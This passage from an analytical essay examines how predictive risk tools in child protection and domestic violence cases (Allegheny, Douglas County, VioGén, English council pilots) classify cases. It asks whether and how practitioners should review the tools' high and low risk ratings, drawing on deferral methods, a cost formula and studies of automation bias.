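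Missing information seems to explain some of the low ratings. VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. She had been tired during the police interview and wanted to go home, and her neighbours told the newspaper that police had not interviewed them. Another woman, Luz, was repeatedly rated low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell officers everything. Her rating rose to extreme after a lawyer who specialised in such cases helped her.

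A low rating could also discourage other people from acting. Hemid's brother-in-law said that when he asked her public lawyer for help, he was told the police would do nothing because the score was low. In a 2016 case, a judge refused a restraining order, citing the negligible rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. The husband killed the woman about a month later. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a judge who let a father keep seeing his children, partly because of a low rating. The father killed both children in 2018. When Allegheny County screens a report in, it avoids this danger by keeping the score from investigators, but a closed report has no later stage at which someone might take a fresh look.

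Police accepted VioGén's rating about 95% of the time. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reported that officers could raise a rating by hand. The New York Times described a general power to overrule the software, so officers may also have been able to lower ratings. If they could only raise them, a careless officer could fail to add protection a woman needed but could not reduce the protection the software had recommended.

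In January 2025, the government announced a new version, VioGén 2. The software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Police must enter more information about each victim, agencies can share information more easily, and some women will get personalised protection plans. The extra information addresses a likely cause of the errors. Removing the bottom label may matter less, since women can still receive a low rating, and 84% of active cases were at the bottom of the scale before the change.

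### The case for closing low-scoring reports

If the county investigated every report, it would put many families through an unnecessary visit. Staff presumably chose to investigate the more worrying low-risk cases, but 84% of the children in those cases came from families that the county did not accept for services. Allegheny County DHS lists fewer intrusive investigations among the tool's main aims.

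The closures have not visibly made children less safe. Staff closed 81% of low-risk reports under the protocol and 69% of comparable ones before the tool, but the share of children removed within 180 days of a closure stayed at about 0.3% to 0.4%. Those rates are based on very few children, about four under the protocol and ten before it, and include only harm that somebody later reported.

Supporters also argue that closing these reports lets investigators spend less time on families that need no help and more on children in danger, such as those being starved. In its *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services warned that the expected rise in neglect reports would overwhelm caseworkers and delay services.

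However, the protocol seems to have freed little staff time. Before the tool, staff investigated 31% of the children who would have met the protocol's conditions, which is lower than the 48% that Allegheny County gives for its lowest-risk cases. The share then fell to 19%, so staff investigated roughly 200 fewer children in eleven months, or about 130 fewer after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the periods. Staff investigated about 10,000 children in general referrals over the same months, so this was a reduction of 1% to 2%.

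The researchers' adjusted figures imply that the high-risk protocol led to about 1,100 more investigations of children than staff would have carried out before the tool. Other policy changes may explain some of these, but the time saved on low-scoring families would have covered only a small part of the extra work. To save much more time, the county would have to raise the cut-off again or lower the age limit. Either change would mean closing reports on more children whose outcomes it cannot see.

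## Why check both extremes, and not only the uncertain middle?

According to Allegheny County, the high-risk protocol covered 24% of all reports there in 2019 and the low-risk protocol covered 4%. For the other 72%, the software made no recommendation and staff had full discretion. Staff therefore already had to decide each case in the middle of the scale, and a report could go through without anyone weighing it only if it scored at one of the ends. An office that makes more than 80 screening decisions a day has little time to review those reports properly.

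### Four premises

The argument for having a practitioner review both ends has four premises:

1. Agencies attach actions to the ends of the scale. A top score can start an investigation, and a bottom score can close a report.
2. Mistakes at both ends are grave, and they differ in kind. At the top, the agency intrudes on a family that did not need it. At the bottom, it neglects someone who needed help.
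3. The practitioner has facts about the case that the tool lacks.
4. The agency owes the person affected a reason, and that reason should come from someone who can change the outcome.

If all four hold, a practitioner with the power to change the outcome should assess each high-risk or low-risk case before the agency acts on the classification.

Premise 1 is empirical, and anyone can check it by reading an agency's procedures. It holds for Allegheny, but less well for Douglas County, where the score is only advice and a team has to discuss every report whatever its score.

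Premise 2 is partly empirical and partly moral. Researchers can count mistakes and study how they affect people, but they can't use data to determine how many unnecessary investigations are as bad as missing one child who needs help.

Premise 3 is empirical, and how far it holds depends on the tool. The first version of the Allegheny tool ignored what the caller alleged. The county added allegations to the second version, partly because screeners might have found the scores less believable without them. But the new entries are crude. For neglect, the computer records a 1 if the report contains an allegation in that category and a 0 if not, so a boy in dirty clothes and a boy close to starvation can produce the same entry. The screener who took the call knows which boy it is. According to Allegheny County DHS, Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners used such details to work out what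 was causing a family's trouble, and then used that account to decide whether to rely on the score.

Premise 4 is moral, and Green (2022) describes the tension behind it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Judges, social workers and others who apply public policy to individuals must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and they cannot fully do both. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that justice to an individual requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics and context. He also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who doubts that a general right to a human decision is wise.

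An appeal is a real remedy for people who know what the agency decided, but it is nearly useless for a child whose report the county closed. A person therefore has to check low-risk cases before they close, because probably nobody will look at them afterward.

### The case for spending time on the middle

The most serious objection is that, even if all of this is true, staff time is scarce. An hour spent on a report that the tool has almost certainly classified correctly can't be spent on one that could go either way.

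Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as the "reject option", which allows a classifier to leave a case undecided. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the standard solution, Chow's rule, under which the classifier gives its most probable answer only when its confidence is high enough. In the simplest version, a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and passing the case to a person counts as a loss of r, so the classifier should pass on any case where its chance of being wrong exceeds r. If a wrong answer is as bad as ten referrals, r is 0.1, and the software decides every case in which its confidence is at least 90%.

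Researchers judge such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it decides itself, and its risk, the error rate among those cases. If the software decides 800 of 1,000 reports and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 2%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets a target risk and looks for the selection rule that meets it with the highest coverage. An agency could likewise choose an acceptable error rate and let the software decide as many reports as that rate allows.

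There is some evidence from medicine that dividing the work this way helps. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors misread about 5.5% of the images, and an algorithm that read every image misread 4%. When the researchers gave some images to the algorithm and the rest to doctors, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so doctors could leave those to it, and several doctors could look at each hard image instead.

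Local evidence also supports the objection. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, staff screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases and screened out 27% of the highest-risk ones, according to slides in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Using Integrated Data to Support Practice*. If reviewers returned to those habits, they could undo much of the ranking's benefit.

That ranking contains information that a simple rule would miss. In *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017) tested a rule that flagged any report naming someone with at least two earlier reports in the past year. The rule flagged 21% of reports, and 15% of the children in them went into placement within two years. When the researchers flagged the same number of reports by risk score instead, 27% of the children in them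 went into placement within two years.

But the evidence about the old screeners is weaker than it looks. The 2017 report and the slides both give 25% as the share of reports at the top of the scale that staff screened out. For low-risk reports, the 2017 report says staff screened in 24%, half the figure on the slides. The two documents may define the lowest-risk group differently. Both also measure the screeners' decisions against the model's own ranking, and some screeners may have heard something on the phone that justified their choice.

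The screeners' decisions were somewhat related to what happened later. In the county's older records, 13% of children whose reports were screened in went into placement within two years, compared with 5% of those whose reports were screened out. Part of the gap arises because screening in a report leads to an investigation, which is the usual route to placement, so the gap can't be used to measure how good the screeners' judgement was.

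### High rank, moderate probability

The child protection tools' predictions are not most certain at the top end of the scale, so the objection to checking both extremes rests on a false assumption there.

Raghu and colleagues describe a simple measure of an algorithm's uncertainty, m(1 − m), where m is the estimated probability of the event. It is zero when m is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when m is one half. In tests of Allegheny's second version, about 55% of reports with a score of 20 led to a placement within two years. That gives 0.55 × 0.45, or almost 0.25, so whether placement will follow a score of 20 is about as uncertain as it can be.

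Vaithianathan and colleagues give figures for the first version that allow the same calculation for the whole scale. The last column shows the number of children in fatal or near-fatal cases.

| Group | Share of reports | In placement within two years (p) | p(1 − p) | Fatal or near-fatal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 0.018 | 7 |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 0.042 | 19 |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 0.081 | 37 |
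| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% | 0.173 | 60 |

Uncertainty rises all the way up the risk scale, so if staff should check the least certain predictions first, they should start with the reports the software has already marked for investigation.

The second version's high-risk flag appeared to be right more often. About 48% of the flagged reports led to a placement, although the county's text gives a figure of around 43%. Both rates are much higher than the 22.3% in the table, partly because the county tested the second version only on reports that staff had investigated, and counted a report as a success if any child in it went into placement. Even so, more than half of the flagged reports did not lead to a placement.

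At the low end, the tool's prediction for each case is much more certain, so the argument for review has to rest on the number of cases and on how little anyone learns about them. The low group in the table held a fifth of all reports and 7 of the 123 fatal or near-fatal cases. A review could not necessarily have prevented all seven, because the count includes children harmed before or at the time of the report. The incident came more than 50 days after the referral in only 18 cases across all four groups.

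In the tests of the second version, 7.6% of low-risk reports led to a placement. This figure again covers only investigated reports, from households where every child was over 12, so it probably overstates the rate among all low-risk reports. Even so, the county cannot safely ignore every family that meets the conditions for automatic closure.

A defender of the objection can answer that a decision can be easy even when its outcome is uncertain. Suppose failing to investigate when a child needs it counts as 100 units of harm, and an unneeded investigation counts as 10. Investigating then does less expected harm whenever the chance that the child needs it is above 10/110, or about 9%. A 35% chance is well above that, so the decision to investigate is easy. On these numbers, the hardest decisions are in the group labelled "high", which has a rate of 8.9% and is in the upper middle of the scale.

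A person should check cases in the middle because the tool's results there are uncertain. Cases at the extremes need checking too, because a practitioner may know something decisive about a family that the tool can't calculate, and this may change the right action however clear the numbers looked.

### When software should defer to a person

Later research on dividing work between people and software takes the person's knowledge into account. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) criticises the older approach for treating the model in isolation and proposes "learning to defer", which trains the model to get the best result from the whole system, including the human decision-maker. It minimises a total of this kind:

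total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

The model can decide a case itself or pass it to a person. It should pass on a case whenever the person is likely to do better, even if the model is confident. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. One predicts the outcome. The other learns from samples of the expert's past decisions and chooses whether the model or the expert should make the prediction.

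Raghu and colleagues also got better results by estimating the doctors' error and the algorithm's error separately for each image and comparing the two than by using their simple uncertainty measure. Their research therefore supports sending a case to a person wherever the person is likely to do better, which could be at either extreme and not only in the middle.

Child protection agencies would struggle to apply the method because it requires knowing who was right. In the eye study, several doctors had graded each test image. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that the ideal data for predicting harm would follow children whom the agency left alone after a report, but such data are never available. Because of the selective labels problem, outcome data are most incomplete for closed reports.

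The person's performance can change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem and cites another 2026 paper on allowing for an expert's fatigue. A screener may judge less well near the end of a long shift than in the morning, so a rule fitted to their morning performance could send them too many cases when they are tired.

### The English pilots of 2020

English councils have evidence of how often predictive models wrongly rate cases as high or low risk. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built models with four councils over 18 months and published the results in September 2020. The councils chose eight outcomes to predict, such as whether a child whose case had closed with no further action would later need a child protection plan or go into care. The researchers tested the models on past cases with known outcomes.

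Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk. When they flagged a child, they were wrong six times out of ten. Adding text from social workers' reports improved some models and worsened others.

A model can be right about almost everyone it rates as low-risk and still miss most of the children at risk, because so few children are at risk overall. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021) reports that for seven of the eight outcomes, only 2% to 7% of cases were at risk. In a group of 1,000 children with 50 at risk, a model with the average error rates would flag about 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss the other 40 at-risk children. Those 40 would be among 975 unflagged children, about 96% of whom would not be at risk.

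Before starting, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision, which summarises how many of a model's flags are correct across different thresholds. None of the 24 models reached this mark, which the researchers considered too low for practical use anyway. Ten models scored above 0.65 on another common measure, the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen at-risk case scores higher than a randomly chosen case not at risk. The researchers called this an "easy win" because it mostly reflected correct answers about the many children who were not at risk.

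Allegheny County reported about 0.76 on that second measure for the second version of its tool. The outcomes and populations differ from the English ones, so this score doesn't show that the tool would have failed the English test. The Allegheny flag caught 54% of the reports that led to placement, compared with one in five for the English models, but it did so by flagging nearly a quarter of all reports.

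The researchers worried most about the children their models had missed. They warned that a reassuring result could discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern. In the study's poll of 129 social workers, 34% thought that nobody should use such tools. Only 26% supported the most popular use, which was finding families who could benefit from early help.

The use of prediction in England continued after the study. Michael Sanders, the centre's executive director, said it was time for the sector "to stop and reflect", and challenged anyone who believed in such tools to publish how well theirs worked. The Department for Education said it expected more councils to use machine learning or AI in the coming years. Jenny Coles, then president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, pointed out that the study was not meant to settle whether the technology could ever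 work. What Works for Children’s Social Care's *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children’s Social Care*, published earlier in 2020, had set out conditions under which using the technology could be justifiable.

Sanders later called for regulation to force councils and suppliers to disclose how accurate their models are, according to *Automating analysis*, a University of Oxford workshop summary. At the workshop, a project manager from Somerset County Council described models the council had built itself to find young people at risk of exploitation or of dropping out of education and work. He thought they were better suited to targeting early help than to social work, where the risks are already known to be high. Essex's data specialist said his council kept a "human in the loop".

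In 2024, the government published *Guidance for developing data analytics tools*, with chapters on testing, bias and oversight. It gives councils advice, which is less than Sanders had asked for. In the foreword to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024), the chief executive of a London council explained that councils keep trying such tools because their core spending power had fallen by 27% in real terms since 2010, while demand had grown.

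### What one review is worth

The English results put errors among flagged children at about 60%, and errors among the rest at a few per cent. How much a reviewer can do about either depends on the reviewer. For a single case, the net value of a review is:

value = e·d·H − (1 − e)·w·K − c

- e is the chance that the classification is wrong.
- d is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong classification.
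- H is the harm avoided by correcting it.
- w is the chance that the reviewer overturns a right classification.
- K is the harm done by overturning it.
- c is the cost of the review.

The first term is the good that reviewers do by catching mistakes. The second is the damage they do by making new ones.

Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a blog post on a government site, shows both in stories about an invented London social worker called Molly. In one, the tool rates a child who has missed a week of school as low risk. Molly rings the mother, who sounds so erratic that Molly suspects psychosis and escalates the case. Corrections like this raise d. In another, neighbours report shouting and crying, and the tool again gives a low rating. Molly sends the case for assessment because she heard that morning about a child who died after similar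 reports. If the low rating was right, her decision adds to w. In a third, Molly has misgivings about a child who has had bruises for three weeks, but she accepts the low rating. A reviewer who often does this has a low d.

The values below are invented, though the error rates resemble real ones. At the low end, let e be 0.02, close to the 1.8% placement rate in Allegheny's low group. Let d be 0.3, w 0.03, K 5 and c 0.2. At the high end, let e be 0.65, as for a score of 20 in Douglas County, with d and c unchanged, H at 10 and K at 100. (An unneeded investigation counts as 5 at the low end and 10 at the high end, on the assumption that investigators look harder at a family with a long record.)

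| For every 1,000 reviews | Low end, w = 0.03 | High end, w = 0.03 | High end, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classifications | 20 | 650 | 650 |
| Wrong ones corrected | 6 | 195 | 195 |
| Right ones overturned | 29 | 11 | 35 |
| Net value per case | +0.25 if H = 100; −0.11 if H = 40 | +0.70 | −1.75 |

At the low end, reviewers catch six mistaken closures and send investigators to 29 families who did not need them. This review is worthwhile if a missed child counts as 100, and it breaks even at about 58. At 40, the reviewers still do more good than harm, but not enough to justify their time. A quicker check would be worthwhile at 40 if its time counted as less than 0.09 per case and it caught as many mistakes.

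At the high-risk end, the result depends mainly on how often reviewers close a report that deserved an investigation, and time hardly matters. Review helps if they close 3% of such reports, breaks even at 5%, and does serious damage at 10%.

With these harms, wrongly closing one high-scoring report does as much harm as ten correct closures prevent, so more than ten in every eleven overrides have to be right. For low-scoring reports, with H at 100, finding one child prevents as much harm as twenty unneeded investigations cause, so one correct override in 21 is enough before counting staff time. A reviewer can therefore act on a hunch about a low-scoring family, but should have firm grounds for closing a high-scoring report.

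Those standards follow from the moral weights in premise 2, which people will disagree about. A parent who has been through an investigation might count an unneeded one as 30 instead of 10. The reviewers with w at 0.1, who did so much damage at the high end, would then be worth +2.15 per case. The formula also treats a top score as wrong whenever no placement follows, but some of those families will have needed help short of placement. Counting them as correctly flagged would lower e and make overriding more dangerous.

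No choice of weights can rescue a reviewer who cannot tell a right classification from a wrong one. Suppose reviewers overturn both equally often, so that d equals w. The formula becomes:

value = d × [e·H − (1 − e)·K] − c

The bracketed term is −2.9 at the low end with H at 100, and −28.5 at the high end with H at 10. It is negative whenever the default is the better choice before review. If it were positive, the agency should reverse the default, which would be cheaper than hiring people to overturn it at random. So if the agency has set its defaults sensibly, a review can be worth its cost only when d is greater than w, and at the high end d has to be several times greater.

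Holding extra facts is therefore not enough, because practitioners also have to use them well. Green reviewed research on people working with algorithms and concluded that most of it suggests people cannot reliably do the checking that policies ask of them. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works before it adopts the tool. That evidence would be measurements of d and w in the formula, taken separately at each end of the scale.

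## Do practitioners catch the tool's mistakes?

After Allegheny County launched its tool in August 2016, a software fault showed call screeners wrong scores. Their decisions still matched the correct scores more closely than the ones they were shown, which is the strongest evidence that practitioners can catch a tool's mistakes. Researchers could not have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant giving staff false information about real children.

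### Wrong scores on the screen

The fault was in how the software looked up records. It returned zero for some facts about a family when the true value was different, so the score left out part of the family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the right records and compared staff decisions with both the original and corrected scores. A "correct" score here is the one the model would have produced from the right records, and it could still be a poor guide to what would happen to the child.

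The researchers used referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out those the county had to investigate by law, those about families already under investigation and those without a score. Staff could choose whether to investigate the remaining 11,802.

Among reports showing the same score, screeners were more likely to investigate those whose score was too low, so they were not simply following the screen. Of the reports showing a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They also screened in around 30% of the reports showing the very lowest scores, but only a small fraction of the reports whose correct score was that low. Staff investigated reports that should have carried the "mandatory" flag at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

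The investigations mostly supported these choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half for services when the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators didn't see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Staff also paid some attention to the tool. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the flag, and this rose to 71% afterwards.

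The correction was weaker at the top of the scale. Staff screened in 66% of all reports that showed the flag, and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. They therefore overturned 43% of the wrong flags (d in the formula for the value of a review) and about a third of the right ones (w). In the worked example for high scores, d had to be several times w. This comparison is rough, because a correctly calculated flag can still appear on a report about a family that needs no investigation, and staff are then right to overturn it.

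### What the second analysis added

In 2022, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, published a fuller analysis under the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They compared 12,680 referrals from before the launch with 10,946 from after it, allowing for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener, since some screeners are stricter than others.

The score shown was exactly right in only 22% of the later referrals, too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were out by more than five points. But the flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it.

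Staff were more likely to investigate a referral with too low a score than one with the same correct score and no error (odds about 1.7 times as high). These investigations were also more likely to lead to services or to reopen an old case (odds about 2.8 times as high).

This result is slightly odd, because screeners who saw through every error would have investigated both groups at the same rate. The likely explanation is that the fault affected riskier families more often. The researchers could partly predict from a case's characteristics whether its score would be wrong, which supports this. So the study shows that screeners didn't follow the tool blindly, but not how good they were at spotting its errors.

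There was also some sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When the flag appeared by mistake, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high as without it, and those investigations were less likely to find a family that the county would help. This group included only 41 referrals, and the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

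Staff therefore coped well with a misleading score, but perhaps less well when the score came with a default action. The screeners who screened in so many low-scoring reports had only a number to disregard, because the county attached no default to low scores until November 2018. It is unknown whether staff would screen in as many wrongly scored reports under the later low-risk protocol.

Screeners seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Consultants surveyed 18 of them in early 2017 for Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). Thirteen said that scores occasionally seemed inaccurate, and two said this happened a moderate amount of the time. Nine said they would tell a supervisor, three went back to the records, and one contacted the technology staff. But the screeners apparently worked around individual bad scores without finding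 the fault that caused so many of them.

### How often supervisors override the flag

Supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins in the tool's early period. Allegheny County DHS takes this figure from *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). Other counts are higher. De-Arteaga and her co-authors found that staff screened in 66% of flagged reports, which implies that they closed 34%. The department's own 2019 figure of 61% implies that they closed 39%. The counts probably cover different months and leave out different reports. Under the second version of the tool, only 18% of the children covered by the high-risk protocol went uninvestigated.

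None of these rates shows whether the overrides were right. A low rate could mean that the flag is accurate or that supervisors have stopped checking it.

Early on, screeners trusted their own judgment more than the software. They rated each case's risk and the threat to the child's safety from 1 to 3, then multiplied the two ratings. Their decisions followed the result more closely than the tool's score. They had reason to rely on their own ratings, because the first version of the tool ignored the allegation. Chouldechova and colleagues, who include the tool's builders, warned that this version could easily miss an acute incident that a caller had described.

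They also described how people make the mistake of judging each call without considering the family's history. In many of the serious cases that the county reviewed, staff had closed several earlier calls. Each closure was defensible on its own, but the calls together suggested that the family needed attention. A supervisor who overrides a high score because the current allegation sounds minor may be repeating that mistake.

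### Inside the Douglas County meetings

The Douglas County transcripts give some indication of what staff were thinking, which override rates don't. The county recorded 52 team meetings soon after it introduced its tool, and 41 of the recordings saved properly. They cover 207 reports. Teams saw a score for only some of these, because the county was running a trial that randomly assigned which teams could see it. Those teams were supposed to form an initial view before looking at the score.

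Eiermann and colleagues timed these discussions, which ranged from one to 40 minutes and averaged just over 12. On average, practitioners spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and three on deliberation.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, and mostly disregarded those in the middle. One caseworker who saw a 12 called it "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as "useless". A team that was unsure about a complicated report looked up the score, but it was an 8 and did not help them decide.

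When a score matched the team's view, the discussion ended. Caseworkers said that a low score on a report they wanted to close "makes sense". Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score.

Caseworkers discussed scores far more when they disagreed with them, and mostly talked about what was wrong with the score. One team closed a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. Another team attributed a high score to old allegations against a parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight. In four cases, caseworkers justified closing a report by saying that the family already had a social worker or that a parent had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. Caseworkers sometimes guessed the score before looking. One guessed 8, heard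 that it was 15, and decided to "stick with 8".

Some of these explanations were probably right, since the caseworkers had information that the model lacked. But they had little technical training in the tool, some admitted that they had not read the training materials, and they were guessing when they blamed a high score on a parent's drinking. If a team can find a reason to dismiss any score it dislikes, it will dismiss some accurate scores as well.

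Only two decisions changed. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, and argued that the team could not rule out abuse. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker wanted somebody to talk to the family, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a joint investigation.

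Both changes were towards taking more action. Similarly, teams that saw scores in the larger trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Caseworkers seem to fear missing a child at risk more than making an unnecessary visit.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions across the reports (β = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), but the sample is too small to rule out a strong association in either direction. Within the margin of error, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from 85% lower than at a score of 1 to three times as high.

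An association close to zero would be surprising, because two competent assessments of the same danger should agree fairly often even when they are independent. In Allegheny, staff were already investigating high-scoring reports more often before they could see the scores. In Douglas, the association may be weak because the teams were deciding whether an allegation justified an investigation, while the model estimated the chance of a later placement. The transcripts do not include what happened to the children, so they cannot show who was right.

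### When agreement comes from the same gap

 A team and a tool that agree look like two separate checks, but they may share a single blind spot.

The shortest discussions in Douglas County concerned families with no earlier contact with the agencies, and allegations that were in the past or clearly too mild to act on. Families like these also tend to score low, because the model has little data on them. Suppose a neighbour notices only a small part of a bad situation. The team reads a mild report, the model returns a score of 2, and everyone takes the agreement as confirmation, even though both results came from missing information.

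Something similar can happen with high scores. Caseworkers read the family's history before they saw the score, which is largely a summary of that history. One said that a family with 29 earlier reports was bound to score high. When a long record alarms the team and also produces a score of 20, the team has counted the same record twice.

These findings come from one county in the first months it used its tool, and the staff knew that researchers would study the recordings. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a much larger study, also suggests modest effects. It used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, the county's computers could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones, so the researchers could compare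 the two.

Teams with access to the score screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining families to a gentler type of assessment. Their decisions on higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were small and faded over time, which the researchers attribute partly to office routines and staff discretion. Vaithianathan led the team that built the Allegheny tool, so she had no obvious reason to understate its influence.

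In Douglas County, high scores occasionally changed a decision, whereas here low scores did. Changes prompted by low scores are harder to check because they lead to more closures.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green accepts that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, but treats this as an exception. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress staff discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

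An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each decision. People who exercise real discretion often make mistakes too. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges frequently depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release.

Policies on meaningful involvement usually call for a reviewer who understands the tool and weighs all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. In other experiments, people still relied too heavily on automation after training and explicit instructions to check it.

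His most basic objection is that judging when a tool's predictions are wrong is harder than making a prediction unaided. Agencies buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green also argues that these policies shield bad tools from criticism. An agency can promote its software as more accurate than people and then, when critics point to errors, reply that people make the decisions. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm's precision while calling it only a "second opinion". Allegheny County has argued that its tool has few if any unintended harmful effects because workers are willing to use their own discretion. Green says an agency that would not trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve the tool or stop using it.

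He finds a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing, but it upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A score has no purpose if it must never change a decision, and Douglas County's teams were close to having such a score.

One good reply to Green is that many studies count an override as a mistake whenever it makes a prediction less accurate, but call screeners do more than predict. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners weigh the risk of placement alongside other considerations, such as what the caller said and whether someone has recently investigated the family. A screener can therefore believe the score and still have good reason to close the report.

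The other reply is that even a well-built tool can develop a fault, and an agency can't fix a fault it has not found. Allegheny's software produced bad scores for months, and during that time the screeners' own judgement protected many of the families.

Neither reply answers the criticism that staff discretion can serve as cover. Staff still investigated more than half of the families who got the mandatory flag by mistake, so the county would be wrong to offer that discretion as a guarantee against the tool's mistakes.

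### Automation bias and selective adherence

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a screener closes a worrying report because it scored only 3. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a supervisor sends an investigator to a family only because the tool flagged them. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

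A recent experiment suggests that aversion may be the more common of the two. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment had a military setting, and it tested only errors of commission, so it does not show whether people overlook a problem that the software fails to flag.

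The kind of task probably matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly used problems with a knowable answer, such as a fault in an aircraft. Algorithm aversion is more common in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. Screening a report about a child is closer to forecasting, which fits with how readily the Douglas teams dismissed unwelcome scores.

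Officials may also follow a tool's advice selectively, accepting it when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc examined this "selective adherence", along with automation bias, in a 2022 article on public sector decisions. In social care, an official might believe a high risk score for a poor family but explain away the same score for a rich one. An agency's override rate could look acceptable while this was happening.

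Green cites some evidence of a related problem in courts, from studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Fogliato and colleagues looked for unequal treatment in Allegheny and did not find that staff followed the tool's recommendations differently by race or neighbourhood poverty. They also worked out what would have happened if the tool had chosen which reports to investigate, with the total number of investigations unchanged.

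| Share of referrals screened in | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Child in a poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| No child in a poorer neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine points both before and after the launch, and would have been 15 if decisions had followed the tool alone. The gap between neighbourhoods fell from five points to one, but would have been 11 under the tool alone. Staff kept both gaps smaller than they would have been under the tool alone because they considered things other than the score. The study could still have missed some selective adherence, because it measured the poverty of the neighbourhood, not of the family the screener was judging.

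### Why the findings differ

The reviewers who did well had information that didn't come from the tool. Allegheny's screeners had spoken to the caller and could open the family's records, so when the software replaced part of a history with zeros, they could still look up the true history. According to the department's summary of research in Colorado, staff there relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources. An officer with a facial recognition match has much less information to check it against.

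But information alone may not be enough to catch mistakes. Spanish police had interviewed the women whose risk VioGén rated, yet still accepted its rating about 95% of the time. The software calculated that rating from the officers' own answers, so it may have seemed to include everything they already knew.

The Spanish officers perhaps lacked a judgement of their own to compare with the rating. Douglas County's teams reached a first view before they saw the score. In Allegheny, three of the screeners Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed said they had settled on a recommendation before running the tool. The software also locked a screener's own ratings of risk and safety once the score appeared.

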